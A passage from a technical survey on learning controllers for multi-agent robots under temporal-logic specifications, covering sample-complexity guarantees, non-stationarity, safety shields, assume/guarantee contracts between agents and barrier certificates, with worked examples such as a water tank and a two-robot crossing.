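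An engineer who wants to keep LTL has to know something about the environment. The algorithm of Perez and colleagues needs the recurrence time T. T must be large enough that, under any policy that chooses its action from the current product state alone, a run of T steps has probability at least 1 − ε of entering a group of states it will never leave and visiting each state in the group twice. After T steps, the robot has very probably seen the behaviour that will continue for ever.

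The algorithm counts a state-action pair as known once it has sampled the pair k times. Until then, it assumes the pair is certain to lead to success. It repeatedly computes the best policy for this optimistic model, runs the policy for T steps and updates the model. The optimism sends the robot towards unknown pairs. Training stops when the current policy can reach only states whose actions are all known.

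Their grid example has 12 product states, 4 actions and a recurrence time of 19. With ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.1, their formula sets k at about 71 million samples per state-action pair. The theorem then guarantees, with 90% confidence, a policy within 6ε = 0.3 of the best. This is a weak guarantee for so much data, although training took only about 40 minutes in simulation. Every policy they obtained at this setting was optimal, and they suspect that a much smaller k would be enough.

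If the engineer knows only the smallest transition probability p_min, Perez and colleagues derive a limit on the recurrence time,

T ≤ 2|S| · ln(ε/2) / ln(1 − p_min^|S|),

where |S| is the number of states. For the grid, with a smallest probability of 0.2, this gives about 22 billion steps instead of 19. The bound on the total number of samples grows roughly with the cube of T, so replacing the true recurrence time with this limit makes the guarantee useless in practice.

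Palasamudram and colleagues need no such knowledge, but their guarantee holds only in the long run. At stage k, their algorithm assumes that no transition has a probability below 1/2ᵏ, so stage 10 covers p = 0.001 and stage 20 covers p = 0.000001. The permitted error and failure probability also halve at each stage. Because the failure probabilities have a finite sum, the algorithm returns a suboptimal policy in only finitely many stages, with probability 1. The theorem is about reaching a target, but solving an LTL problem in an MDP amounts to reaching the states from which the agent can satisfy the formula with certainty.

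The user still doesn't know which stage is the last bad one. On nine standard benchmarks, the quality of the policy typically stopped changing at stage 2. On one of them, the upper and lower bounds on the probability of success began to converge only around stage 16, so they couldn't confirm the policy was right until long after the algorithm had found it.

| Approach | Guarantee | Cost |
|---|---|---|
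| Finite horizon | near-optimal policy after a number of samples known in advance | no requirements without a deadline, and a larger product |
| Discounted logic | near-optimal policy for the discounted meaning | may favour speed over the probability of success |
| Known recurrence time or minimum probability | near-optimal policy for full LTL | someone must supply a correct value, and the number of samples can be enormous |
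| Guessing the minimum probability in stages | only optimal policies from some stage on | nobody knows when that stage has come |

### When the neighbours learn too

All of these results assume a fixed MDP. In a Markov game, the MDP that robot 1 faces includes robot 2's policy. If robot 2 follows the policy πₜ at time t, the probability that robot 1's action a₁ leads from state s to s′ is

Pₜ(s′ | s, a₁) = Σ πₜ(a₂ | s) · P(s′ | s, a₁, a₂),

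with the sum running over robot 2's actions a₂. The physics, P, stays the same, but Pₜ changes whenever robot 2 updates its policy. Researchers call such an environment non-stationary.

Averaging more samples no longer brings an estimate closer to the truth. If robot 2 raises its probability of entering from 0.1 to 0.8, as in the earlier example, and robot 1 averages over equally many steps before and after the change, its estimate is about 0.45, which matches neither the old probability nor the new one. Proofs that single-agent learning converges rely on such averages settling to the values of a single MDP.

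Two learners can also keep each other from settling on a policy. Suppose both robots retrain every night on what the other did that day. If both waited on Monday, each learns that entering is safe, and on Tuesday both enter and collide. Each then learns to wait, and on Wednesday both wait again. The robots keep alternating between waiting and colliding, even though each update is the best response to what the other robot did the day before.

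Neighbours that learn also undermine the assumption of a known minimum probability. Many learning algorithms try random actions less often as training continues. If robot 2 does this, the probability that it enters at an unexpected moment can fall below any minimum robot 1's engineer has assumed, even though every probability in the physical environment is large.

One remedy is to treat all the robots as a single learner that chooses their joint action. This keeps the MDP from changing as the robots learn, but ten robots with five actions each have 5¹⁰, or almost ten million, joint actions.

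### Teams that learn from temporal logic

Hammond and colleagues developed Almanac, which they describe as the first multi-agent learning algorithm for LTL with guarantees of correctness and convergence. The agents act as a team. Given formulas φ₁ to φₘ and weights w₁ to wₘ, they maximise

w₁ P(φ₁) + … + wₘ P(φₘ).

Almanac deals with non-stationarity by updating different quantities at different speeds. The agents hold their policies fixed while they estimate how good those policies are and in which direction to change them, and then they update the policies. This requires every agent to follow the same schedule, so the theorem doesn't cover an agent that another company trains in its own way.

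If each agent learns only its own policy, Almanac converges to a local optimum, where no agent can improve the team's result by changing its policy alone. Suppose two robots must leave a building through the same door. They succeed with probability 0.6 if both use door A, 0.9 if both use door B, and 0 if they choose different doors. Both using A is a local optimum, because a robot that switches to B alone makes the team fail. To guarantee the global optimum, the team in effect needs one controller that sees everything. Every agent has to store a policy for the whole team and share a source of random numbers with the others, so that they all pick the same joint action.

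The theorem is also asymptotic, so it doesn't bound the number of samples needed to learn good policies, and an error remains if the neural networks can't represent the necessary policies. It requires every state of the product game to be reachable from every other under any policy. Taken literally, this excludes an automaton for "never collide", which stays in its rejecting state after the first collision, unless the random restarts during training count as transitions.

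Hammond and colleagues compared Almanac with the exact optimum on small random games with up to five agents and 512 states. After 5,000 training episodes, the weighted probability of success differed from the optimum by 0.21 on average over all settings, and by 0.54 in the worst setting. They call these experiments preliminary. For larger games, the model checker that computed the optimum ran out of time or memory.

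### Agents that learn an equilibrium

When each agent has its own goal, there is no common score to maximise. In *Specification-Guided Learning of Nash Equilibria with High Social Welfare*, Jothimurugan, Bansal and colleagues (2022) give each agent its own temporal specification and look for an ε-Nash equilibrium, in which no agent that changes only its own policy can raise its probability of success by more than ε. They prefer equilibria with a high average probability of success across the agents.

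Their example has four cars at an intersection. The black car's goal is to cross before the green and orange cars, while the other three cars each have the goal of crossing before the black car. The blue car must also stay a car's length ahead of the green and orange ones. If the black car waited for ever, the other three could succeed. The algorithm rejects this solution because the black car can do better by driving into the gap behind the blue car, and the others can't stop it. It eventually finds an equilibrium in which only the black and blue cars succeed.

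The algorithm first trains joint policies as if the agents were cooperating, and ranks them by average success. It then tests each agent's incentive to deviate in a two-player zero-sum game, where all the other agents form a coalition that tries to minimise the deviator's probability of success. If the deviator still gains too much, the algorithm rejects the joint policy. Otherwise, it adds the coalition's strategies to the policy as punishments.

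Jothimurugan and colleagues prove that any policy the algorithm returns is an ε-Nash equilibrium with high probability. The runs have a fixed length, so the obstacle that Yang and colleagues identified doesn't arise. But the algorithm may return nothing even if an equilibrium exists, and it needs a simulator that can resume from any previously visited state. The number of partial policies to train can grow exponentially with the number of agents.

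The equilibrium also depends on the punishments. A punishing car may have to give up its own goal to block another. If it keeps learning after installation, it may find it does better by not punishing, which would again give the black car a reason to deviate.

### Specifications that compare runs

Some requirements compare several runs, which an LTL formula can't do. For example, robot 1 should act the same way in any two runs where its camera has shown the same images. Such requirements are called hyperproperties, and the logic HyperLTL expresses them by adding "for all runs" (∀) and "for some run" (∃) to LTL.

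In *HYPRL*, Hsu, Rafieioskouei and Bonakdarpour (2025) use HyperLTL to train several agents. In one example, a firefighter has to put out three fires on a small grid while a medic rescues two victims. The two must stay within two cells of each other, and the medic may enter a burning cell only after the firefighter has put out the fire. The specification has the form ∀τ₁ ∃τ₂ ψ, meaning that for every path τ₁ of the firefighter, the medic has a path τ₂ such that ψ holds.

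HYPRL replaces "for some path" with a function that takes the firefighter's path as input and returns the medic's. It then computes a robustness value for ψ, using minimum and maximum as in STL, and gives this value to a standard learning algorithm as the reward. On the 3 × 3 grid, the trained agents needed about 144 steps on average to rescue the victims, compared with 787 for agents trained on a hand-written reward.

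Hsu and colleagues prove that an optimal neural network yields optimal policies for the formula, but they don't prove that training finds such a network. The formula can be true even when no suitable policy exists, because τ₂ may depend on the whole of τ₁, including its future, while a policy can use only what has happened so far. At the crossing, for every path of robot 1 there is a path on which robot 2 enters exactly when robot 1 waits. But robot 2 has to choose at the same moment as robot 1, so no policy can guarantee that it follows this path.

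The experiments also included two agents that had to reach their goals without colliding. Hsu and colleagues trained them with the multi-agent algorithm CQ-learning by itself, with CQ-learning plus a shield that blocks unsafe actions, and with CQ-learning using HYPRL's reward. The table gives average steps and collisions after 1,000 training episodes.

| Map | CQ-learning alone | With a shield | With HYPRL |
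|---|---|---|---|
| ISR | 28.0 steps, 0.19 collisions | 17.4 steps, 0 | 7.6 steps, 0.25 |
| Pentagon | 36.5 steps, 0.28 collisions | 75.2 steps, 0 | 11.9 steps, 0.53 |
| SUNY | 12.0 steps, 0.01 collisions | 11.5 steps, 0 | 12.5 steps, 0 |
| MIT | 41.3 steps, 0.20 collisions | 33.5 steps, 0 | 23.2 steps, 0 |

HYPRL's agents were the fastest on three of the four maps. On two of those three, they collided, although their specification forbids it. They averaged more collisions there than CQ-learning alone, but the results varied too much between runs to show that HYPRL made collisions more frequent.

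## Constraining agents while they learn with shields and contracts

A shield separates safety from learning. Before training starts, an algorithm works out which actions are safe in each state, and the learner may then choose only among those. The reward only has to describe the task, because the shield blocks unsafe actions regardless of their reward. In experiments by Hsu and colleagues, only the agents with a shield avoided collisions on all four maps.

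### A shield for the tank

For the tank whose users draw at most one unit, the game solver found that the controller may choose "on" at level 1, either action at level 2, and "off" at level 3. These permitted actions already form a shield. Suppose a learner controls the pump and the price of electricity changes during the day. Without the shield, the learner might let the tank run dry while electricity is expensive. The shield prevents this, and the learner can only learn when to pump at level 2, for example when electricity is cheap.

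*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) describes two ways to attach a shield. Before the learner chooses an action, a pre-shield gives it a mask, which lists the permitted actions. At level 3 the mask contains only "off". A post-shield lets the learner propose any action and replaces an unsafe proposal with a safe one.

Post-shields work with any learning algorithm, while pre-shields need one that accepts masks. But a post-shield can distort what the agent learns by replacing its actions. Suppose the agent proposes "on" at level 3 and the shield switches the pump off. If the agent records the result under "on", it will learn that pumping at level 3 is harmless. Melcer, Amato and Tripakis (2022), in *Shield Decentralization for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, therefore train the agent twice on each such step, once with the action the shield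 executed and once with the rejected proposal and a penalty.

The shield guarantees that the tank stays in range during and after training. The tank starts at a level between 1 and 3, and every permitted action leads to another such level, whatever the users draw. This proof uses the model and the table of permitted actions but not the learner's policy, so it also holds for a policy that changes every night. The shield has to stay in place after training because the learner has never seen the tank overflow, and its policy may well choose "on" at level 3 without it.

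In *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications*, Corsi, Mallik and colleagues (2025) call a shield minimally intervening if it overrides an action only when that action could take the system out of the states from which the shield can guarantee safety. The tank's shield meets this definition because both actions it forbids could take the level out of range.

### What the guarantee depends on

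The model must include every transition that can happen. For example, if a user draws two units at level 1, the tank falls to 0 even though the shield has switched the pump on. The model can leave out rewards and, for a guarantee without exceptions, probabilities. To prevent collisions, Melcer and colleagues modelled only how the agents' relative positions change, and left out the walls.

The shield must also receive the right state. If the gauge reads 2 when the level is 3, the shield permits "on" and the tank may overflow. If a neural network reads the gauge from a camera image, the guarantee depends on the network's accuracy.

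The requirement may change while the agent is running, for instance when a robot discovers new obstacles. Computing a new shield then could take too long, so Corsi and colleagues compute one shield per possible obstacle in advance. When the robot sees several obstacles, their algorithm keeps only the actions that all the corresponding shields permit. This can leave a state with no actions, for example if one shield permits only "left" and another only "right". The algorithm removes such states and the actions that could lead to them, and repeats until nothing changes. In their experiments, this was up to five times faster than computing a new shield. The robot must also treat everything it cannot yet see as unsafe, because otherwise it might already be unable to stay safe when an obstacle comes into view.

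### Making sure that something happens

Every safety property that a controller can meet has a single most permissive shield, which allows every action that any safe controller could take. Corsi and colleagues note that liveness properties lack such a shield. Suppose the tank must become full infinitely often. A controller may leave the pump off at level 2 any finite number of times before pumping. A table that allows everything these controllers do has to allow "off" on every visit, so a learner could leave the pump off for ever.

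Anand, Nayak and colleagues solve this problem with counters in *Follow the STARs* (2025). Their shield works on a trained policy that assigns a probability to each action. An algorithm first computes which actions the agent must never take, which it must eventually stop taking, and which it must keep taking as long as it keeps getting the chance. In the tank example, "on" at level 2 is an action the agent must keep taking.

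Suppose the trained policy pumps at level 2 with probability 0.1. After c visits to level 2 without pumping, the shield raises the weight of "on" to 0.1 + γc, leaves the weight of "off" at 0.9, and rescales both to sum to 1. With γ = 0.1, the probability of pumping is 0.4 after five such visits and 0.7 after twenty. The shield also removes any action whose probability has fallen to a threshold θ. With θ = 0.05, it removes "off" after 170 such visits, so the pump must run, and c then returns to zero.

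If there is always some chance that the users draw nothing, the tank becomes full infinitely often with probability 1. Anand and colleagues prove the corresponding result for every requirement that a parity automaton can express, from any state where a controller can meet that requirement. The algorithm takes the possible transitions as input but doesn't need their probabilities.

A smaller γ changes the policy less but allows longer delays. If a controller can meet the requirement from every state, the designer can choose γ and θ to keep the discounted reward as close to its original value as they like, because the shield then intervenes mainly at late steps, where rewards are heavily discounted. An engineer who needs the tank full by a particular time still has to write a deadline into the specification.

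### Accepting a small risk

In some environments no action is completely safe. Pranger and Könighofer's tool, TempestPy, computes a risk for each action a in each state s:

risk(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) · r(s′),

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′, and r(s′) is the lowest probability of an accident that any policy can achieve from s′. The shield permits actions whose risk is at most a threshold δ. If there are none, it permits the least risky ones.

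The experiments with TempestPy used two small grid worlds, with five training runs per setting. In one, the agent had to cross tiles beside lava, where it slipped with probability 0.1. With δ at 0.01 or 0.001, the shielded agents earned high rewards early in training and fell into the lava only a few times. Unshielded agents also reached a reasonable reward but kept falling in throughout training. In the other grid world, the agent had to avoid an opponent that patrolled a fixed route. TempestPy computed this shield for the worst case, as if the opponent were trying to catch the agent. With δ = 0, the agent quickly learned to reach its goal and avoid the opponent, while the unshielded agent never learned to avoid it reliably. TempestPy currently lists every state individually, which limits it to small state spaces.

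The threshold applies to each action separately, on the assumption that the agent acts as safely as possible afterwards, but a learner doesn't have to. If it takes 100 actions that each carry an immediate risk of 0.01, the probability of at least one accident is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63.

Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, instead set a threshold for the probability that the whole run satisfies an LTL formula. They don't assume that the engineer knows the transition probabilities. Their method estimates them from samples, with a margin of error, and computes the shield for the worst probabilities within that margin. They prove that the shield admits exactly the policies that are safe in this worst case. The guarantee for the real environment holds only with high confidence, because the true probabilities may lie outside the margin.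 Melcer, Amato and Tripakis, in *Learned Shields for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, train a shield without a given model or safety specification.

### Separate masks for two robots

At the crossing, the safe joint actions are (0,0), (1,0) and (0,1), where 1 means "enter". Suppose only robot 1 has a customer, so the team earns most from (1,0).

A central shield treats the two robots as one player and permits all three safe joint actions. *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2021) introduced such shields for learning agents, along with a version that divides the map among several smaller shields. An agent at a border requests to move from one shield to the next, and stays where it is if the next shield rejects the request. With either version, the robots need to communicate at every step, because whether robot 1 may enter depends on what robot 2 is about to do.

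Robots that can't communicate need separate masks. Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli (2026), in *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, use the crossing to show how much reward the robots can lose as a result. If each mask has to be safe whatever the other robot does, it permits only waiting. This keeps the robots safe but rules out (1,0), which is also safe and has a higher reward.

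Any pair of separate masks that permits all three safe joint actions also permits the unsafe one, because if each robot may enter and chooses independently, both may enter. Separate masks always permit a rectangle of joint actions, meaning every combination of an action from robot 1's mask with one from robot 2's. At the crossing, the largest safe rectangles are {0,1} × {0}, in which only robot 1 may enter, and {0} × {0,1}, in which only robot 2 may.

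Melcer and colleagues find such a rectangle by starting from a central shield. In each state, their algorithm picks one safe joint action, then tries to add further actions for each agent, one at a time. It keeps an addition only if every resulting combination is safe. Starting from (0,0), it can add "enter" for robot 1 because (1,0) is safe. It must then reject "enter" for robot 2 because that would allow the unsafe (1,1), so robot 1 has the right of way.

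This keeps (1,0), but only by luck. The algorithm ignores rewards, and if it had considered robot 2 first, it would have kept (0,1) instead.

Each agent must also be able to work out the shield's next state without seeing what the others did. In an example from Melcer and colleagues, each agent controls a valve, and water flows through an open valve only some of the time. An agent that sees no water from another valve can't tell whether that valve is closed. If the shield's next state depends on whether the valve is closed, the agents may use incompatible masks, so the algorithm also rejects additions that would cause such ambiguity. In several test tasks, agents with separate shields performed about as well as agents with a central one, and neither group violated the specification.

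### Masks for agents that see different things

The algorithm assumes that all agents can work out the same description of the current state. In *Shield Decomposition for Safe Reinforcement Learning in General Partially Observable Multi-Agent Environments*, Melcer, Amato and Tripakis (2024) point out that most real tasks don't meet this condition.

*Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Yang and Yoshida, 2026) gives each agent a shield that tracks every situation consistent with what the agent has seen and permits only actions that are safe in all of them. If no such action exists, the shield fails. Yang and Yoshida tested the shields with robots that had to reach targets on a 4 × 4 grid with nine obstacles. The robots chose at random among the permitted actions.

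| Robots | How far they see | Shield | Runs with a collision | Runs with a shield failure | Runs in which all reach their targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | – | none | 72.7% | – | 27.3% |
| 2 | 2 cells | permissive | 0% | 0% | 92.9% |
| 2 | 0 cells | permissive | 0% | 32.5% | 29.5% |
| 3 | – | none | 96.9% | – | 3.1% |
| 3 | 2 cells | permissive | 0% | 2.2% | 53.3% |
| 3 | 1 cell | permissive | 0% | 41.4% | 25.6% |

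The shields prevented every collision, but when the robots could see little, the shields often had no safe action left to allow. A more cautious shield never failed, but it mostly made the robots stand still. With this shield, two robots that could see two cells reached their targets in only 5.1% of runs.

### Promises in a fixed order

Melcer and colleagues start from a central shield because synthesising separate shields directly may be undecidable, as distributed synthesis is in general. But a central shield can require too much computation. In *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems*, Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling (2024) avoid computing one by letting some agents rely on guarantees about how others behave.

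Their main example is a line of cars in which every gap must stay between 0 and 200 metres. Each car sees its own speed, the speed of the car in front and the gap between them. A car in the middle can't guarantee even the gap ahead of it, because the car behind may hit it, and a collision halts both cars and leaves them unable to move.

Brorholt and colleagues construct the shields for a line of cars from back to front. The rearmost car has nobody behind it, so its shield needs no assumptions to guarantee that it will never hit the car ahead. That car's shield can then assume that nothing will hit it from behind, and so on up the line. The cars don't need to communicate while driving because their shields rely on guarantees fixed in advance.

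Brorholt and colleagues tried to compute a central shield for two controlled cars behind a lead car. For the full range of gaps, less than 3% of the computation was complete after 12 hours. When they reduced the maximum gap to 50 metres, the central shield took 78 minutes to compute, while separate shields for the cars took 3 seconds. For the full range, one car's shield took 6.5 seconds, and they could reuse it for all nine controlled cars in a line of ten.

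The shields also made training easier. Since no car can hit the one ahead, each car's experience depends only on the cars in front of it. The cars can therefore learn one at a time from front to back, so that none has to adapt to others that are still learning. Training aimed to keep the gaps between cars small. Afterwards, the sum of the gaps over 100 seconds was as low as 26,435, compared with 71,871 for random driving. A single learner that chose the actions of all nine cars barely improved on random driving.

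The fixed order prevents circular reasoning, which can make an unsafe design look safe. Suppose each robot at the crossing promises to wait whenever the other waits. Both can enter without breaking their promises, because each must wait only if the other does. Someone who used each robot's waiting to justify the other's might wrongly conclude that both will wait.

The method needs an order in which to make the promises, and an engineer has to devise suitable promises. Brorholt and colleagues call this an art and leave automating it to future work.

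### Contracts in which agents rely on each other

Some systems have no natural order. If the cars drive on a ring road, every car has another behind it. Each can guarantee that it will keep its distance only if the car behind does the same, so no car's guarantee can be established first.

Adalat and colleagues handle such cases by checking all the promises together. Each agent i gets a local obligation φᵢ, which is a safety formula in LTL about propositions assigned to that agent. The list of obligations, one per agent, is the contract. At the crossing, a contract could be the timetable

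φ₁ = G (¬odd → ¬enter₁) and φ₂ = G (odd → ¬enter₂).

Robot 1 stays out at even steps, and robot 2 stays out at odd steps. Together, these obligations imply the system-wide requirement G ¬(enter₁ ∧ enter₂).

The algorithm translates each obligation into an automaton that enters a bad state as soon as the agent has broken it. It then combines the environment's state with the states of all the automata and solves a safety game on these combined states. The computation resembles the one for the tank, except that it looks for a rectangle of actions instead of a single action:

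W₀ = all combined states

Wₖ₊₁ = { x : no automaton is in a bad state in x, and for some rectangle R₁ × … × Rₙ, every joint action in the rectangle leads from x only to states in Wₖ }

The iteration stops when it removes no more states. The algorithm certifies the contract if the initial state is still in the set and the obligations imply the overall requirement. In each remaining state, it chooses a large rectangle, made up of one non-empty set of actions Rᵢ for each agent i, and gives each agent its set as a mask.

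For the timetable, the rectangle is {0,1} × {0} at odd steps and {0} × {0,1} at even steps. Robot 1 can therefore use (1,0) at every odd step, and robot 2 can use (0,1) at every even step.

| Masks at the crossing | Permitted joint actions | What the robots need |
|---|---|---|
| Central shield | (0,0), (1,0), (0,1) | communication at every step |
| Safe against every choice of the other robot | (0,0) | nothing |
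| Decomposed central shield | (0,0) and either (1,0) or (0,1), regardless of reward | a shield on both robots |
| Timetable contract | (0,0) and (1,0) at odd steps, (0,0) and (0,1) at even steps | a shield on both robots and a shared count of the steps |

The circular reliance is sound because the proof is by induction over time steps. On the ring road, no cars have collided at the start. If none have collided by some step, no combination of actions that the masks permit causes a collision at the next. Each car's assumption about the car behind therefore holds at every step. The conditional promises at the crossing failed because nothing excluded (1,1). The joint computation excludes it because it checks every combination that the masks permit.

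The contract also solves the problem of the neighbour that retrains overnight. It makes robot 1's earlier assumption, G (odd → ¬enter₂), an obligation for robot 2, and robot 2's shield enforces it whatever robot 2 learns.

Adalat and colleagues state as a separate condition that each agent must be able to work out its own mask from its observations and knowledge of which contract is in force. If robot 2 loses count of the steps, it may use the even-step mask at an odd step, and the proof no longer applies.

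### Choosing a contract during training

Many contracts may be safe, but agents earn more under some than others. If robot 1 has most of the customers, a contract that gives it two steps out of three may be better than strict alternation. Adalat and colleagues therefore build a library of contracts before training. Their program generates short candidate formulas for each agent, combines them into contracts and keeps those it can certify.

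During training, a selection algorithm treats the contracts as options whose value it has to discover. The agents train under one contract for a block of five or ten episodes, and the algorithm records the team's average reward. After trying every contract once, it chooses the one with the highest value of

recent average reward + β √( log(1 + N) / N_C ),

where N_C is the number of blocks under contract C, N is the total for all contracts, and older blocks count for less. The second term favours contracts that the agents haven't used for a while. These deserve another try because the agents' policies have improved since then.

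The algorithm may change the contract only between episodes, because in the middle of an episode the agents could be in a state from which the new contract can't guarantee safety. The robots must also switch at the same time. If robot 1 adopts a new timetable one step before robot 2, both may enter. Within an episode, the proof for a single contract applies, so the agents remain safe throughout training even if the algorithm makes poor choices.

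Adalat and colleagues also prove that if some certified contract in the library permits an optimal safe policy at every state the policy reaches, then the best reward available through the library equals the best reward of any safe policy. They do not prove that the selection algorithm finds that contract or that the agents learn the policy.

### Results in six environments

Adalat and colleagues compared 15 algorithms in six cooperative environments, with three runs of a million steps for each setting.

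| Environment | Requirement | Contracts checked | Contracts certified | Separate shields possible without a contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car Platoon | keep a safe gap | 12,001 | 22 | yes |
| Flatland (trains) | never end in deadlock | 4,097 | 337 | yes |
| Level-Based Foraging | never fail when loading food | 4,097 | 390 | yes |
| Connector | keep reserved routes clear | 4,097 | 81 | no |
| RWARE (warehouse) | make way for robots with requested shelves | 1,369 | 16 | no |
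| Pressure Plate | keep a way back open for the runner | 2 | 1 | no |

In Pressure Plate, two agents, the holders, stand on plates to keep doors open while a third, the runner, goes through. Until the runner reaches the goal, it must always be able to get back. A mask that accounts for every possible choice by the other agents must keep the runner out of the doors, since either holder might step off its plate. Under the certified contract, the holders must stay on their plates until the runner reaches the goal, so the runner may go through.

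Where ordinary separate shields were possible, agents with contracts earned higher rewards than agents with those shields. Their rewards approached those of a central learner with a central shield, which would need communication after training. Contracts also added little to the training time. With the learning algorithm IPPO, runs took 0.73 to 1.04 hours with contracts, and 0.77 to 1.06 hours with ordinary shields where those were available. These times exclude building the library.

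The experiments are a weaker test of the selection algorithm. In every environment, at most two contracts in the library required more than the overall safety formula. Pressure Plate had only one contract, so the algorithm had no alternatives to choose from. In Level-Based Foraging, Adalat and colleagues set β to zero because the algorithm would otherwise have kept selecting safe contracts that yielded little reward.

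The method also needs a finite model that represents the safety problem exactly, and the number of combined states in its game grows exponentially with the number of agents. Brorholt and colleagues avoid this growth by computing each shield from what one agent observes. In their version of the car example, they shielded ten cars with speeds from −10 to 20 metres per second and gaps of up to 200 metres, while Adalat and colleagues used three cars, speeds from 0 to 2 and gaps of up to 20.

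### Contracts with success probabilities

In the method of Adalat and colleagues, obligations are safety properties that must hold in every run. An agent can rarely guarantee that it will complete a task in every run. *Assume/Guarantee Contracts for the Compositional Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning of Heterogeneous Teams* (Klukas and Neary, 2026) uses contracts in which an agent guarantees, with at least a given probability, that it will complete a subtask within a time limit.

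In the main example, a knight, a rook and a king move through a maze as in chess. They must press coloured plates to open gates so that the king can reach a throne. An automaton describes the task, and each of its transitions stands for an event such as "yellow plate pressed". The yellow plate must be pressed twice. The first time, only the knight can reach it, by jumping over a wall. Later the rook has to press it while the knight holds down the blue plate.

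Klukas and Neary therefore treat each occurrence of an event as a separate subtask, so that they can assign the two occurrences to different agents. Each subtask gets a small automaton with three states: the team may need the event later, the event is possible now, or the team no longer needs it. They prove that these small automata, running in parallel, reproduce the original automaton exactly. The theorem requires the original to be deterministic and to have a single final state that the team can reach from every state. Earlier methods had to search for a division of the task and then check that it was correct.

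The team works on one subtask at a time, with one agent active while the others follow an idle policy. The proof assumes that idle agents don't interfere with the active one. This holds in the maze because several pieces may share a square. At the crossing, it would hold if idle robots waited outside, but not if one stopped in the middle.

The training algorithm starts without information about which agent is good at which subtask. It assigns the subtasks, trains the agents, estimates each success probability from 128 trial episodes and then revises the assignment. In the maze, after about 0.94 million steps, the king succeeded in 1% of attempts at the first yellow plate and 55% of attempts to reach the throne. The algorithm switched to another route and later assigned two of the plates on that route to the knight. After 2.75 million steps, every estimated success probability on the new route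 was at least 98%.

### Observed success and guaranteed success

On three other benchmarks, with five training runs each, Klukas and Neary observed a final success rate of 100%. In separate timing tests, three comparison methods took about 7 to 11 times as long as the new method to complete a fixed amount of training. Those tests were short, with three runs each, and didn't measure the time to reach a given success rate. The comparison methods trained neural networks, while the new method used tables of values, so the difference may have little to do with contracts. Klukas and Neary say that the tests don't establish a speedup for full training.

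The 100% success rate was observed in trials, not proved. The contract requires a success probability that holds from every state in which the subtask can begin, but the trial episodes start from only a sample of these states. If a policy always fails from 1% of the starting states and always succeeds from the rest, the chance that 128 randomly chosen episodes all miss the bad states is 0.99¹²⁸ ≈ 0.28. The estimate would then be 1, although the success probability from the worst starting states, which determines whether the contract is met, is 0. Klukas and Neary state that their estimates are not certified bounds, and that certifying them would require bounds that hold for all starting states at once.

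If the probabilities were proved, the contracts would give a bound for the whole team. Suppose a task consists of five subtasks that each succeed with probability 0.95. If they succeed or fail independently, the team succeeds with probability

0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77.

Without independence, the probability that all five subtasks succeed is still at least 0.75. Each subtask fails with probability 0.05, and the probability that at least one fails can't exceed the sum, 5 × 0.05 = 0.25.

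If each of the five subtasks succeeds with probability at least 0.95 from every starting state, the team succeeds with probability at least 0.77. This holds even if the subtasks aren't independent, because the 0.95 bound applies however the previous subtask ended. For the whole team to reach 0.95, each subtask would need a probability of about 0.99.

### When an agent breaks its contract or leaves

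If robot 2's shield fails and robot 2 enters at an odd step, robot 1 may enter at the same time and collide with it. Robot 1's mask permits this because the contract requires robot 2 to wait. A mask that allowed robot 1 only to wait would prevent the collision. The contract gives robot 1 more freedom but makes its safety depend on robot 2.

One broken promise can lead to others. In the line of cars, if a car hits the one ahead, the car that was hit stops and can no longer control its own gap. The automata that track the obligations could raise an alarm if the agents can observe what they need to run them. Robot 1 could then go back to waiting, which is safe whatever robot 2 does, but a moving car may have no such option. Neither Brorholt and colleagues nor Adalat and colleagues guarantee anything about what happens after a breach.

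Replacing an agent is easier. Under the contracts of Adalat and colleagues, a new robot 2 may have any policy, because the proof doesn't depend on policies. But the robot must use the same shield and fit the model that the algorithm used to compute that shield. If the new robot takes longer to clear the crossing than the old one, the algorithm has to certify the contract again.

Under the contracts of Klukas and Neary, a replacement agent must reach the required success probability from every starting state, and it must not interfere when idle. The other agents don't need retraining. But some assignments are impossible however skilled the agent is. For example, the knight can't press the yellow plate while it is holding down the blue one.

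All of this assumes that every agent keeps its shield. If robot 2 belongs to another company and earns a reward for each entry, it could gain by removing its shield and entering at the odd steps that robot 1 leaves free. The methods in this section were designed for cooperative teams or for agents whose shields an engineer controls. To keep the crossing safe with a competitor on it, something outside robot 2's control, such as the pair of barriers from the earlier example, has to enforce the timetable.

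## Training a controller together with a proof that can be checked

The shields in the previous section mostly come from finite tables of states. A drone's position and speed can take any value in a range, and a fine grid over many such variables is too large to store. Engineers can instead train a neural network to control the drone together with a certificate, which is a function that assigns a number to every state. If the way these numbers change from one moment to the next meets certain conditions, the certificate proves that runs of any length meet the specification.

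### Barriers against unsafe states

A barrier certificate B proves a safety property. Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025), in *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*, define it by three conditions, which in words are:

1. B is at least 0 at every initial state.
2. B is negative at every unsafe state.
3. No permitted step leads from a state where B is at least 0 to one where it is negative.

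A run that starts on the non-negative side stays there, so it never becomes unsafe. For the tank whose users draw at most one unit, B(level) = 1 − |level − 2| is a barrier certificate. It is 0 at levels 1 and 3, 1 at level 2, and negative outside the permitted range. The six cases that proved the pump rule correct also prove condition 3.

In continuous time there are no separate steps, so the third condition limits how fast B may fall. Wherever B ≥ 0, it requires

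dB/dt + α(B) ≥ 0,

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. B may fall while it is large but must have stopped falling by the time it reaches 0.

Suppose robot 1 drives towards a person who is standing still, and must stay at least 0.5 metres away. It can brake or accelerate by at most 1 metre per second squared. If d is the distance in metres and v the speed, a suitable certificate is

B(d, v) = d − 0.5 − v²/2,

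where v²/2 is the braking distance. With acceleration a, B changes at the rate −v(1 + a). Full braking makes this 0, so the robot always has a permitted action that keeps B from falling. If α(B) = B, the controller must keep v(1 + a) at or below B. At 1 metre per second, the robot may hold its speed 2 metres from the person, must brake at half strength or more at 1.5 metres, and must brake fully at 1 metre.

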